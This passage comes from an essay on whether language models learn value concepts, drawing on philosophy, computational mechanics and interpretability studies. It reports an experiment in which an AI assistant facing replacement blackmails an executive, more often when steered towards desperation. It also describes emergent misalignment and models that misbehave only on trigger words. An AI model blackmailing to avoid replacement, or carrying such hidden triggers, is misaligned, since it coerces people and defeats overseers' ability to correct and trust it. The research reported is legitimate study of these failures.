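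### Whether the cases have a shape

Philosophers also disagree about whether the things a value word applies to share a feature that can be described without value words. McDowell holds that they may not, and he doubted that someone outside a community's outlook could predict where the community would next apply its words. If he is right that there may be no shared feature, cruel acts may be "shapeless" in non-evaluative terms. A beating, a joke, a long silence or the withholding of a letter can be cruel, but other beatings, jokes and silences are not.

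Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answer that people learn these words from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones, which they could not do unless they had picked up some pattern. Suppose 30% of acts are cruel and no non-evaluative feature of an act affects the odds that it is cruel. A learner given only physical descriptions could do no better than to say "not cruel" every time, and would be right 70% of the time however many examples it saw. People do much better, and agree with one another about cases that none of them has met before.

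McDowell can accept that the cases aren't random, though. Injury can make cruelty more likely without being what cruel acts have in common. He can also accept that learners catch a pattern but say it is evaluative, visible only to people who share the concern behind the word. Jackson also argues from the widely accepted claim that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. It follows that some non-evaluative description fits all the cruel acts and no others. But that description might be an endless list, which nobody could learn from examples. The argument from learning is therefore more important, since it gives a reason to expect a shorter description.

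If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a system with no feelings about cruelty could in principle find the pattern and extend it. This helps to show that value concepts are learnable. But the pattern people learn is in how they were taught to apply the word, so in the town, a learner that extended it faithfully would leave out the servants.

McDowell's view allows that a language model could apply a value word correctly to new cases, because the model can draw on people's responses as well as physical descriptions. Researchers can test whether it does. If the model kept failing however many of those responses it had read, that would support his view. Success would not refute him, because the model might have succeeded by representing the outlook that he says an outsider needs.

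## Whether predictive training recovers the hidden causes of its data

Predicting what people write can give a model their outlook only if predicting data well leads a system to represent what produced the data. The causal argument relied on the same premise. Researchers can test the premise most directly on data whose hidden causes they know, usually because they built the process that generated it. They can also work out mathematically what a perfect predictor would have to represent.

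### What perfect next-word prediction would reveal

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from a simple model of where text comes from. Hidden concepts, such as the language of a passage or the sex of a character, each take one of a limited number of values and may influence one another in any causal pattern. Together they generate both the text so far, x, and the next word, y. If c is a complete setting of all the concepts, then

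p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summed over every c.

This implies that anyone who knew c would learn nothing more about the next word from the text so far.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, f(x), and has another list for each word it might predict. Multiplying the two lists together gives a score, and a higher score makes the word more probable. If training worked perfectly, the resulting probabilities would equal the true ones. Liu and colleagues set the two equal, take logarithms, subtract the equation for one reference word from the equations for the others, and solve for f(x). Under certain conditions, the answer is approximately

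f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b.

Here log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of each possible setting of the concepts, given the text. A is a fixed table of weights and b a fixed list of numbers, so the model's internal state is a weighted mixture of these log-probabilities. This would explain why researchers can often read a concept from a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. It would also explain why they can often change the model's output by steering, which means pushing that activity in a chosen direction.

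The mixture can lose much information. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million possible settings, but f(x) typically contains a few thousand numbers, so many lists of log-probabilities would produce the same f(x). Liu and colleagues isolate a single concept by comparing two texts that differ only in that concept. Their result for this case requires the text to make the concepts almost certain.

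Real text breaks several of the assumptions. No model is trained perfectly. The approximation also requires the text and the next word together to determine the concepts almost completely, but Liu and colleagues point out that a speaker's intent or tone may leave no visible mark on a sentence. As a rough check, they measured how far the outputs of 27 probes were from concentrating on one concept. The result was 0.75, while the theorem requires a value near 0. They call this small and say it is not an estimate of the true quantity, but it does not support the assumption. Finally, the proof uses a few thousand possible next words and requires that seeing one of them instead of another barely change the probabilities of the concepts, which is plausible for "the" and "of" but not for "bonjour".

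Liu and colleagues also tested the theory on real models, using 27 kinds of word pair, such as male and female, English and French, or a verb and its "-ing" form. For each kind, they computed the difference between the model's representations of the paired words and trained a classifier to tell the words apart. Each classifier aligned with the difference for its own concept much more than with the others, even when the two steps used separate halves of the data. This agrees with the theory, but most of the pairs concern grammar or translation. The test also shows only how a model arranges concepts, not whether those concepts generated the text.

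The theorem assumes that human concepts generated the text. If a different set of hidden variables produced text with the same probabilities and met the same conditions, the theorem would apply to them too. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest that language models copy people's compressed picture of the world rather than the world itself. That is a reasonable reading of where text comes from, but they don't prove it.

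### Two machines with the same output

It is easy to build two different mechanisms with the same output. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that we can picture as two sealed boxes, each with a lamp that is either on or off each second. The lamp is never off twice in a row, and after a second on, it is equally likely to be on or off. One box has two internal states. The other has three, because its maker distinguished an "on" that follows an "off" from an "on" that follows another "on".

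| Record of the lamp ends in | State of the first box | State of the second box | Chance that the lamp is on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | B | 100% |
| 01 | A | C | 50% |
| 11 | A | A | 50% |

The two boxes produce any given sequence with the same probability, so nobody could tell from the record which box produced it. A predictor needs only two states, which take 0.92 bits of memory on average. Tracking all three states of the second box would take 1.58 bits without improving any prediction. An optimal predictor with only as much memory as it needs would therefore merge two of them, even though they are physically different.

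Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, generalizes this. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) sort histories into "causal states". Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might come next. No smaller set of states predicts as well. According to *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, any other set that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, as the second box does, because a state that mixed histories from two causal states would make the predictions worse.

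This gives some support to the idea of joints, since all optimal predictors of the same data must make at least these distinctions. But the data determine the distinctions, which may not match the parts of whatever generated the data.

A predictor may also need more states than the generator has. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-state machine that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point can pass through 36 states of knowledge while working out where the machine is in its cycle. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares the smallest generator with the best predictor for two-symbol processes. The gap between them was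 largest when the symbols were almost independent.

The name "causal state" can also mislead. *Causal blankets* (2020) points out that unless the system is fully observed, these states are good for prediction but are not guaranteed to support conclusions about what would happen if things were different. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

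### Belief states inside trained networks

Suppose a machine emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit is next. If she sees 1 followed by 0, she can't tell whether the next bit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. After either pair, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the bit after that is certain to be 0 if she saw 0 followed by 1, and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if she saw 1 followed by 0.

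Her belief state is the probability she gives to each hidden state of the machine, and the two histories give her different belief states even though they lead to the same prediction for the next bit. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may not need to distinguish the two histories at this point. It can look back at the earlier bits when it makes later predictions, so it could wait until the difference affects a prediction.

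Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of processes like this and then looked for belief states inside them. One process had three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, so reproducing them is a demanding test. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the probabilities of the three hidden states reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, but when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

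They also trained a transformer on the machine with the 36 belief states. The distances between its representations of different histories matched the distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For the distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31, so the transformer was representing more than it needed to predict the next symbol. However, the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

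These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. A hand-built transformer predicts the 36-state process perfectly without this linear arrangement. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee the arrangement, and the evidence that training produces it is experimental.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025), transformers and two older kinds of network learned processes that no ordinary machine with finitely many hidden states can generate. One of these processes can be described compactly as a single quantum bit. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but their activity mapped linearly onto that description. It represented the smallest space that supports the predictions, as computational mechanics would suggest, rather than a list of the states of an ordinary machine.

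### Separate causes and more realistic data

The world has many causes acting at once, and a predictor could represent them jointly or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into one of 432 symbols and trained a transformer on the resulting data. Nothing in the data marked a symbol as having five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately would take 10. Over training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the transformer's activity fell to 11.

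The result also held for networks with room for all 242 dimensions, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another and tracking each process separately less accurate. The networks still dropped to using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavy noise they later used more to recover the lost accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that training favours representing causes separately, at least when the causes are nearly independent.

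People react to one another, so their behaviour is rarely independent. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a transformer trained on two hidden processes that influenced each other. A linear probe recovered the belief states for both, with an R² of at least 0.992 by the end of training.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. One language model was steered through eight hidden states as it wrote, and a second model was trained on the resulting text. The second model tracked which state was active, though more noisily than an ideal observer. Its R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model that had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how one led to the next, so most of its success could have come from recognising the style of each state.

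Models trained on ordinary text can do something similar with processes they were not trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, with no further training, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

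Balcells and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity to correspond to a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the predictions depend on that activity. But a belief state contains the prediction for the next letter, and changing only that prediction may be enough to produce the effect. The probes also scored surprisingly well on control sequences with little or no long-range structure, which suggests that the high R² values partly reflect how easy the targets are to fit. The researchers also selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

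### Good predictions without the right mechanics

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to work out the gravitational force on a planet. If the first round of training had organised the model around Newtonian mechanics, it should have generalised from the new examples in line with Newton's law, in which force falls with the square of the distance. Instead, when the researchers searched for a simple formula to describe its answers, they got strange formulas that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

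A model can predict its data well without recovering the hidden causes. For example, if a planet on a circular orbit moved 10 degrees yesterday, it will move 10 degrees today. That rule predicts the planet's position indefinitely without using mass or force, but it can't predict what would happen if the star lost half its mass.

The belief-state experiments are compatible with this result. They show that a trained network can contain the information an ideal observer would have, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested which quantities a model builds on when it learns something new. A model might contain enough information to calculate the force and still not use it during further training, so the test is better evidence about how the model generalises than about everything it represents.

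*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so researchers can display each internal unit's output as an image. Some of the networks evolved over many generations on a website where visitors chose which pictures to breed from. The researchers trained others in the standard way to reproduce the finished pictures. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one connection could open the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the conventionally trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a "fractured entangled representation".

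Both networks had the same output, so the output can't explain why only one was orderly. The training data may be part of the reason. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately, because the mouth never moves. In the experiment with five hidden processes, each process varied independently, and the network separated them. Shai and colleagues cite Kumar's paper and present their own results as a reason for more optimism. But both experiments were far smaller in scale than a large language model, which might well separate some causes and entangle others.

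### Why different models come to agree

If training tends to recover the causes of data, different models should come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One test is whether two models treat the same items as similar. For example, if a vision model places a photograph of a beach close to one of a harbour, a language model should place their captions close together. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more with vision models, though the agreement was far from complete.

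Another possible explanation is that the models all learned from data that people made. People took the photographs, mostly of human-scale things that interested them, and wrote the captions. Even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to record what they wanted to know. Combining these sources would give a model much broader data, but people would still have chosen what to measure.

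Riechers and colleagues found that three kinds of network learned nearly the same representation from the same process, so convergence does not require a particular network design. Because all three learned from the same data, the result doesn't show whether networks trained on different data would also converge.

Agreement between text and images is harder to dismiss, because beaches have sand and water whether or not anyone describes them, and this could make photographs and captions similar. But people choose which beaches to photograph and what to mention about them. A better test would compare a model trained on human writing with one trained on recordings that people had done little to select. If both models learned the same divisions, and the writers didn't know about those divisions, shared human data would be a poor explanation.

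For a model trained on text, the two explanations partly overlap, because people are among the causes of its data. A model that learned how sailors classify clouds would have recovered a real cause of what sailors write. But that classification might not be the one that best predicts the weather, and agreement with another model trained on sailors' logs wouldn't show that it is.

### When to expect recovery

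Varied data make recovery more likely because more of the hidden causes affect what the model has to predict. Suppose the record of the two boxes also included their temperature, and the second box warmed up after each "on" that followed an "off". A predictor would then need all three of the second box's states. The rule of 10 degrees a day would likewise fail on data that included elongated orbits, passing stars and spacecraft firing their engines. A model might still learn a separate shortcut for each, but the more such cases there are, the more shortcuts it could replace by representing the forces the cases have in common. But no amount of data would reveal the second box's third state if nothing in the record depended on it.

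Limited capacity gives a model another reason to represent causes separately, since that takes far fewer dimensions than tracking every combination. But it also forces the model to leave things out. In their 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues expected that the full belief state for natural language would be too large for a transformer to hold, and that a model could represent it only in compressed form.

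Whether a model learns to represent a cause will depend partly on how often that cause affects its predictions. A cause that saves half a bit on one word in 100 saves an average of 0.005 bits per word, whereas one that saves half a bit on one word in 10,000 saves only 0.00005. The number of kinds of context in which the cause appears should also matter, just as the tenant's judgement was more worth representing when it had many effects. A model can use one representation of a storm to predict harbour logs, letters home and insurance claims, and can improve that representation using evidence from all of them.

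## Which value concepts have been found inside language models

Judgements of good and bad affect even more kinds of writing than storms do. If training favours causes that matter in many contexts, value concepts should be among the easier concepts to find inside a real language model.

What counts as finding a value concept is less clear. If a probe can tell passages about cruel acts from passages about harmless ones, researchers can read the distinction out of the model's activity, but the model may never use it. If steering the model along the probe's direction changes what it writes about a schoolmaster, its output does depend on that activity. Even then, the direction could combine separate clues, such as bruises, crying and insults, rather than being a single unit.

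A base model has had only predictive training. Developers usually then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. A value concept in an assistant could come from either stage, so researchers need base models to see what predictive training does by itself.

### Good and bad in the meanings of words

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Many of the ratings were strongly correlated. For example, people tend to call the same things soft and kind. Osgood could therefore summarise dozens of scales, with surprisingly little loss of information, using three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three dimensions appeared in studies of many countries and cultural groups.

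In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether language models have a similar structure. They used embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each word before processing any context. To find a direction for kind–cruel, they took the difference between the embeddings of "kind" and "cruel", did the same for nine other pairs of opposites with similar meanings, and averaged the ten differences. They then measured how far 301 words lay along each of 28 such directions in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and compared these positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

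The correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. In all three models, evaluation captured more of the variation among the words than any other dimension, and bad–good was the scale most closely tied to it. Three dimensions together captured 40–55% of the variation, whereas three of 28 unrelated directions would capture about 11%. The match with Osgood was incomplete because the models' next dimension ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", which is closer to vividness than to potency.

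These directions also affect what the models write. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also associated winter more with "kind". These side effects were larger when the two directions overlapped more. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the pairs that overlapped most. So the models use the kind–cruel direction, but it isn't independent of the beauty direction.

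Embeddings are only the first stage of a model's processing. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the test on activity partway through two Llama models, using 360 words and 32 scales. The best correlations with human ratings exceeded 0.8, and evaluation was again the first dimension, although the next two matched the human ones less well. Steering had about a tenth of the effect on the larger model that it had on the smaller one, both on the steered scale and on the others.

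Neither study compared a base model with its assistant version, and the earlier study's main results come from assistants. But post-training is probably not the source of the good–bad directions, because researchers had already found such directions in much older word-embedding models, which had no assistant training.

The bigger limitation is that this dimension is broad. In the survey, it tracked sick–healthy as well as bad–good, with "fraud" and "thief" at one end and "graceful" and "peace" at the other, so an illness and a swindle both count as bad. Evaluation is therefore a plausible joint for "good" in the widest sense, but a model could have it without any concept of moral wrong, let alone of cruelty.

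Whether evaluation comes out as the leading dimension also depends on the choice of scales, since a questionnaire full of scales like kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly will produce a strong evaluative dimension. Osgood's successors reduced this worry by choosing scales that covered as many kinds of meaning as possible. But researchers still have to choose dimensions to describe the results, and *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues that power, danger and structure describe the essentials of meaning better than the usual three, which include positive–negative. Both sets could fit much the same ratings. If so, the ratings show that evaluation is one efficient way to divide up meanings, but not that it is the only one.

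### Moral categories in base models

To study concepts closer to "cruel" and "fair", researchers have mostly used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and their assistant versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral concerns, plus a set about breaches of mere convention. To find a direction for each concern, they averaged the model's activity over that concern's scenarios and subtracted its average over contrasting ones. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

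In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, the labelled posts scored higher than the comparison posts, so predictive training alone is enough for researchers to read out something about each concern. The differences ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the weak end, a labelled post outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, which inflates them somewhat. The typical labelled post scored below the convention baseline in a third of the layers of the base Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and in 4% of layers after post-training.

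Post-training affected model families differently. It strengthened care in that Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, but weakened all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires an existing moral structure. This seems right if "structure" can include some rather faint signals.

They also steered the models and recorded their answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, so the activity affects the models' answers as well as being readable. The effect in Mistral's base version was only a twentieth as large as in its assistant version, whereas Qwen's base models responded two to four times as strongly as its assistants. Base models have had no special training in answering questionnaires, which might explain Mistral's result but not Qwen's.

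Steering also changed answers on a questionnaire about personal values and on a question about political ideology. Pushing a model towards loyalty, authority or sanctity made it more conservative, as psychologists would expect. This would happen whether the direction for authority represented authority as something to value or the sort of person who talks a lot about authority.

The concerns don't appear to be single units. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. In one Llama assistant, "care" split into several features, including ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a concern worked at least as well as steering with its overall direction in 17 of 20 cases. A model with a direction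 for care may therefore have several narrower concepts that usually occur together, as injuries and crying do in stories about cruelty.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for something the moral concerns share. The study used only OLMo base models, whose developers publish versions saved during training. For each of six concerns, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 32 morally loaded sentences from neutral sentences on the same topic. Each probe amounts to a direction in the model's activity, so the study could compare the concerns by measuring the angles between these directions.

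The average angle between the six directions was about 75 degrees, so the concerns are mostly distinct but have a little in common. The directions would be nearly the same if the model only detected that a sentence was about morality, and at right angles if it had six unrelated categories. For six probes of non-moral distinctions, such as tense, topic and formality, the average was about 89 degrees, so the overlap probably doesn't come from the method.

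The overlap also formed early in training. The table gives it as a cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

| Training steps | Average accuracy of the six probes | Average overlap (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 87% | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 96–98% | 0.29 |

So the model first learned a rough element common to the concerns, then slowly separated them. We would expect roughly this from a system that learned "wrong" before it distinguished betrayal from cheating. But moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and only one of the six non-moral probes concerned positive and negative feeling. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common element may therefore be emotional charge rather than anything moral.

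Most of what distinguished sentences about a conflict between two concerns was specific to the conflict. One such sentence describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Across all 15 pairs of concerns, the directions for the two concerns in conflict together accounted for an average of only about 12% of the conflict's direction, compared with 4% for two concerns that the conflict did not involve.

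These results show only what can be read out of the models, because Reblitz-Richardson did not steer them. The probes learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones rather than cruel acts from kind ones, so they could succeed even if the models did not represent whether an act is right or wrong. Each test used at most 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is weak evidence.

### Emotion concepts and what they change

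Emotion words such as "guilty" and "proud" involve a judgement, although emotions are not values, and the tenant's anger about her rent is one effect of her judgement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They expected to find emotion concepts because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, which is much the same as the reasoning in the causal argument.

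For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories and averaged its activity over them. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction for each one. The main dimension among these directions ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of 45 of the emotions. The researchers did not find this surprising and thought a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same thing.

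Other tests are more informative because the emotion words never appear. In one, a user says he feels great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams but kept the user's cheerful tone, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, so the direction was responding to the danger of the dose.

The emotion directions also influence which activities the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and used the choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Steering an activity towards "blissful" raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering it towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated strongly with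 how well the emotion had predicted the model's choices before steering.

In another test, an assistant at a fictional company reads that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often the assistant resorted to blackmail.

| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
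| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The model uses these emotion concepts, but none of them serves as its concept of acting well. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, whereas they should have had opposite effects if one good–bad dimension controlled this behaviour. Attractive emotions don't always improve conduct either. When a user claimed that his paintings foretold disasters, the unsteered model politely explained coincidence and memory, but steering towards "loving" made it call his ability a profound gift.

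Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the assistant with its base model, using the same directions in both on the assumption that their meaning had not changed. They found broadly similar patterns of emotion. The two versions' preferences among the activities were also very similar, except that harmful and unsafe activities ranked lower for the assistant. In this model, predictive training seems to supply most of the emotional concepts and many of the preferences, while post-training adds much of the aversion to doing harm. This fits the earlier distinction between having a value concept and being moved by it.

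A probe can do well on examples like those it learned from by using quirks of those examples, so a high score alone is weak evidence that it has found a concept. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect emotions that characters felt but did not necessarily show. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 76% of test dialogues, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content.

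### What a narrow fault does to the rest of a model

If a model represents "bad" as a single category, teaching it to do one bad thing might make it do others. A model that represented insecure code, dangerous medical advice and contempt for people separately could learn one of them without the rest of its behaviour changing. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues provided a way to test this when they trained language models on code with security holes. The models began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

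*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an important control: when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The security holes were identical, so they can't explain the difference. The code's apparent purpose did change, and purpose is mainly what distinguishes a malicious programmer from a security teacher.

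According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Turner and colleagues produced the effect without code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues then found that models trained on different faults had changed along nearly the same internal direction. This is the closest the research comes to finding "bad" as a single unit. The same group later argued that training produces the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. If so, the broad division is efficient in roughly the sense that a natural joint requires, though only for a model that already has the relevant concepts.

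*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds evidence that the model uses these directions. Training on four unrelated kinds of harmful data relied on a small shared set of directions that existed before that training began. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activity throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they removed them from the updates to the model's weights, the rate was 26.6%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the harmful data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

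Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misconduct worse. Faulty code and faulty medical advice have little in common except that they are bad for the person who receives them, so mixing them may have made this common element easier to learn.

The title of that work suggests a rival explanation. A model trained on the web has to predict many kinds of writer, including swindlers, trolls and villains in novels, and the harmful data may have taught it that it is now writing as one of them. A villain who sabotages a program would probably also insult its owner, and so would a model that had learned to write as one. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes the work of Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts emergent misalignment and can control it.

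The features that change during harmful training give this explanation some support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training, and classified the features that shifted most by hand. Most had no obvious connection with good or bad conduct. Among those with a recognisable theme, features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to get round a model's restrictions became stronger, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the identity of an assistant became weaker. Sarcasm and roleplay are ways of speaking, and a model could adopt them without changing how it represents right and wrong.

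*Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained certain words or resembled the harmful data. Later harmless training hid the problem from general tests but did not remove it. These results, too, are easier to explain if the model has learned when to play a certain role than if its concept of "bad" has changed.

But the rival explanation may still need a value concept. A swindler, a quack and a saboteur differ in vocabulary, profession and manners. To treat them as the same kind of speaker, a model needs to represent something they share, and willingness to harm people is a good candidate. The value concept would then help define the speaker, whose character explains the behaviour. Asking a model that has had the harmful training to judge acts as well as give advice would help separate the two explanations. If it recommended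 a cruel act and still classified the act as cruel, the training would have changed the role it plays but not the value concept.

### Finer distinctions and other cultures

Models can draw a category's boundary where people do but still differ from people about its internal structure. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They grouped the items by the similarity of the models' representations and compared these groups with people's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. In a model whose training they could follow, most of this agreement appeared in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

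People consider some members of a category better examples than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the similarity between an item's name and the category's name correlated below 0.2 with people's judgements of how typical the item was. If the same is true of value concepts, a model might class both a beating and a sarcastic remark as cruel without representing how much better an example the beating is.

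But none of the 34 categories involved a value word, and the method may miss distinctions that a model represents. "Robin" and "bird" can differ for reasons other than typicality, because one word is more specific and they occur in different sentences. Kozlowski and colleagues compared word embeddings with the difference between the embeddings of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and found correlations of up to 0.7 with people's graded ratings. So embeddings hold a good deal of graded information about at least some evaluative scales.

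Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They scored each set of categories by how compactly it grouped the items, and the models' groups always scored better than the human ones. But they found the models' groups with a procedure that looks for compact clusters, so those groups were likely to score well. The weak match with typicality is better evidence that models and people differ.

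Moral categories show a mismatch too. Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into two families: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson did not find these families in the base models. Care and sanctity grouped together most often, perhaps because sentences about both describe something vulnerable that needs protection. With only six concerns, however, the statistical test could not have reached the usual standard of significance, whatever the models had learned.

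Much less is known about differences between cultures. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training on mostly English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies, and that this skew may persist in models trained on many languages. They also cite Simmons, who found that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The causal argument predicts roughly this kind of adaptation, because a good predictor has to account for what each community means by "fair". But a model trained mostly on one community's text would represent that community's meaning in the most detail.

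Cultures that share Osgood's dimensions can still disagree about where things belong on them. For example, people in two cultures might both rate words mainly as good or bad, but one culture might put "obedience" near "peace" and the other might put it near "fear". Kozlowski and colleagues compared their models only with American ratings, so a model could match those ratings very well and still put "obedience" in the wrong place for most of the world.

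## What each reading predicts when use and referent come apart

A model that puts "obedience" close to "peace" may have learned something about obedience, or only what Americans think of it. A survey of Americans cannot show which, because it records opinions. In ordinary cases, the usage reading and the referent reading predict the same thing. For example, a man who starves his dog out of curiosity is cruel, and people call him cruel. Evidence can favour one reading over the other only in cases where people's use of a word doesn't match what the word refers to.

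The table covers six kinds of case. The last column is for use theorists, who hold that a model has nothing left to learn about a word once it has mastered the word's use, including corrections.

| Case | Usage reading | Referent reading | Use is all there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden from the judge | The model represents the judge's approval, but nothing that classes the act as cruel | It also represents the act as cruel | It calls the act cruel once it has the facts, as speakers would |
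| Known errors of raters | It represents mistaken verdicts just like any others | It represents the right answer as well as the mistake | It represents which verdicts raters would withdraw if challenged |
| Irrelevant rewording | Its verdicts shift about as much as people's | Something inside it stays the same even if the verdict shifts | Its verdicts shift no more than a competent speaker could defend |
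| Moral views that later changed | A model of older text represents only the older views | It groups wrongs that people then accepted with those they condemned | It expects change only where people already had reasons for it |
| Situations nobody has described | It extends verdicts from similar recorded cases | It follows the referent, even against people's first reactions | Nothing settles the case until people do |
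| Growth in capability | It predicts verdicts better, mistakes included | Fact and verdict become easier to tell apart inside it | It comes closer to the most skilful speakers |

To test most of these predictions, researchers need to measure the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Even a model that represented cruelty perfectly would correctly predict that the townspeople approve of beating servants. The referent reading's predictions apply only to data that contain enough evidence of the thing itself, such as injuries and later testimony.

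### Hidden facts and mistaken raters

The best-studied parallel is the word "true". People often call false statements true, so a model of their writing could represent what is true, what people believe is true, or both.

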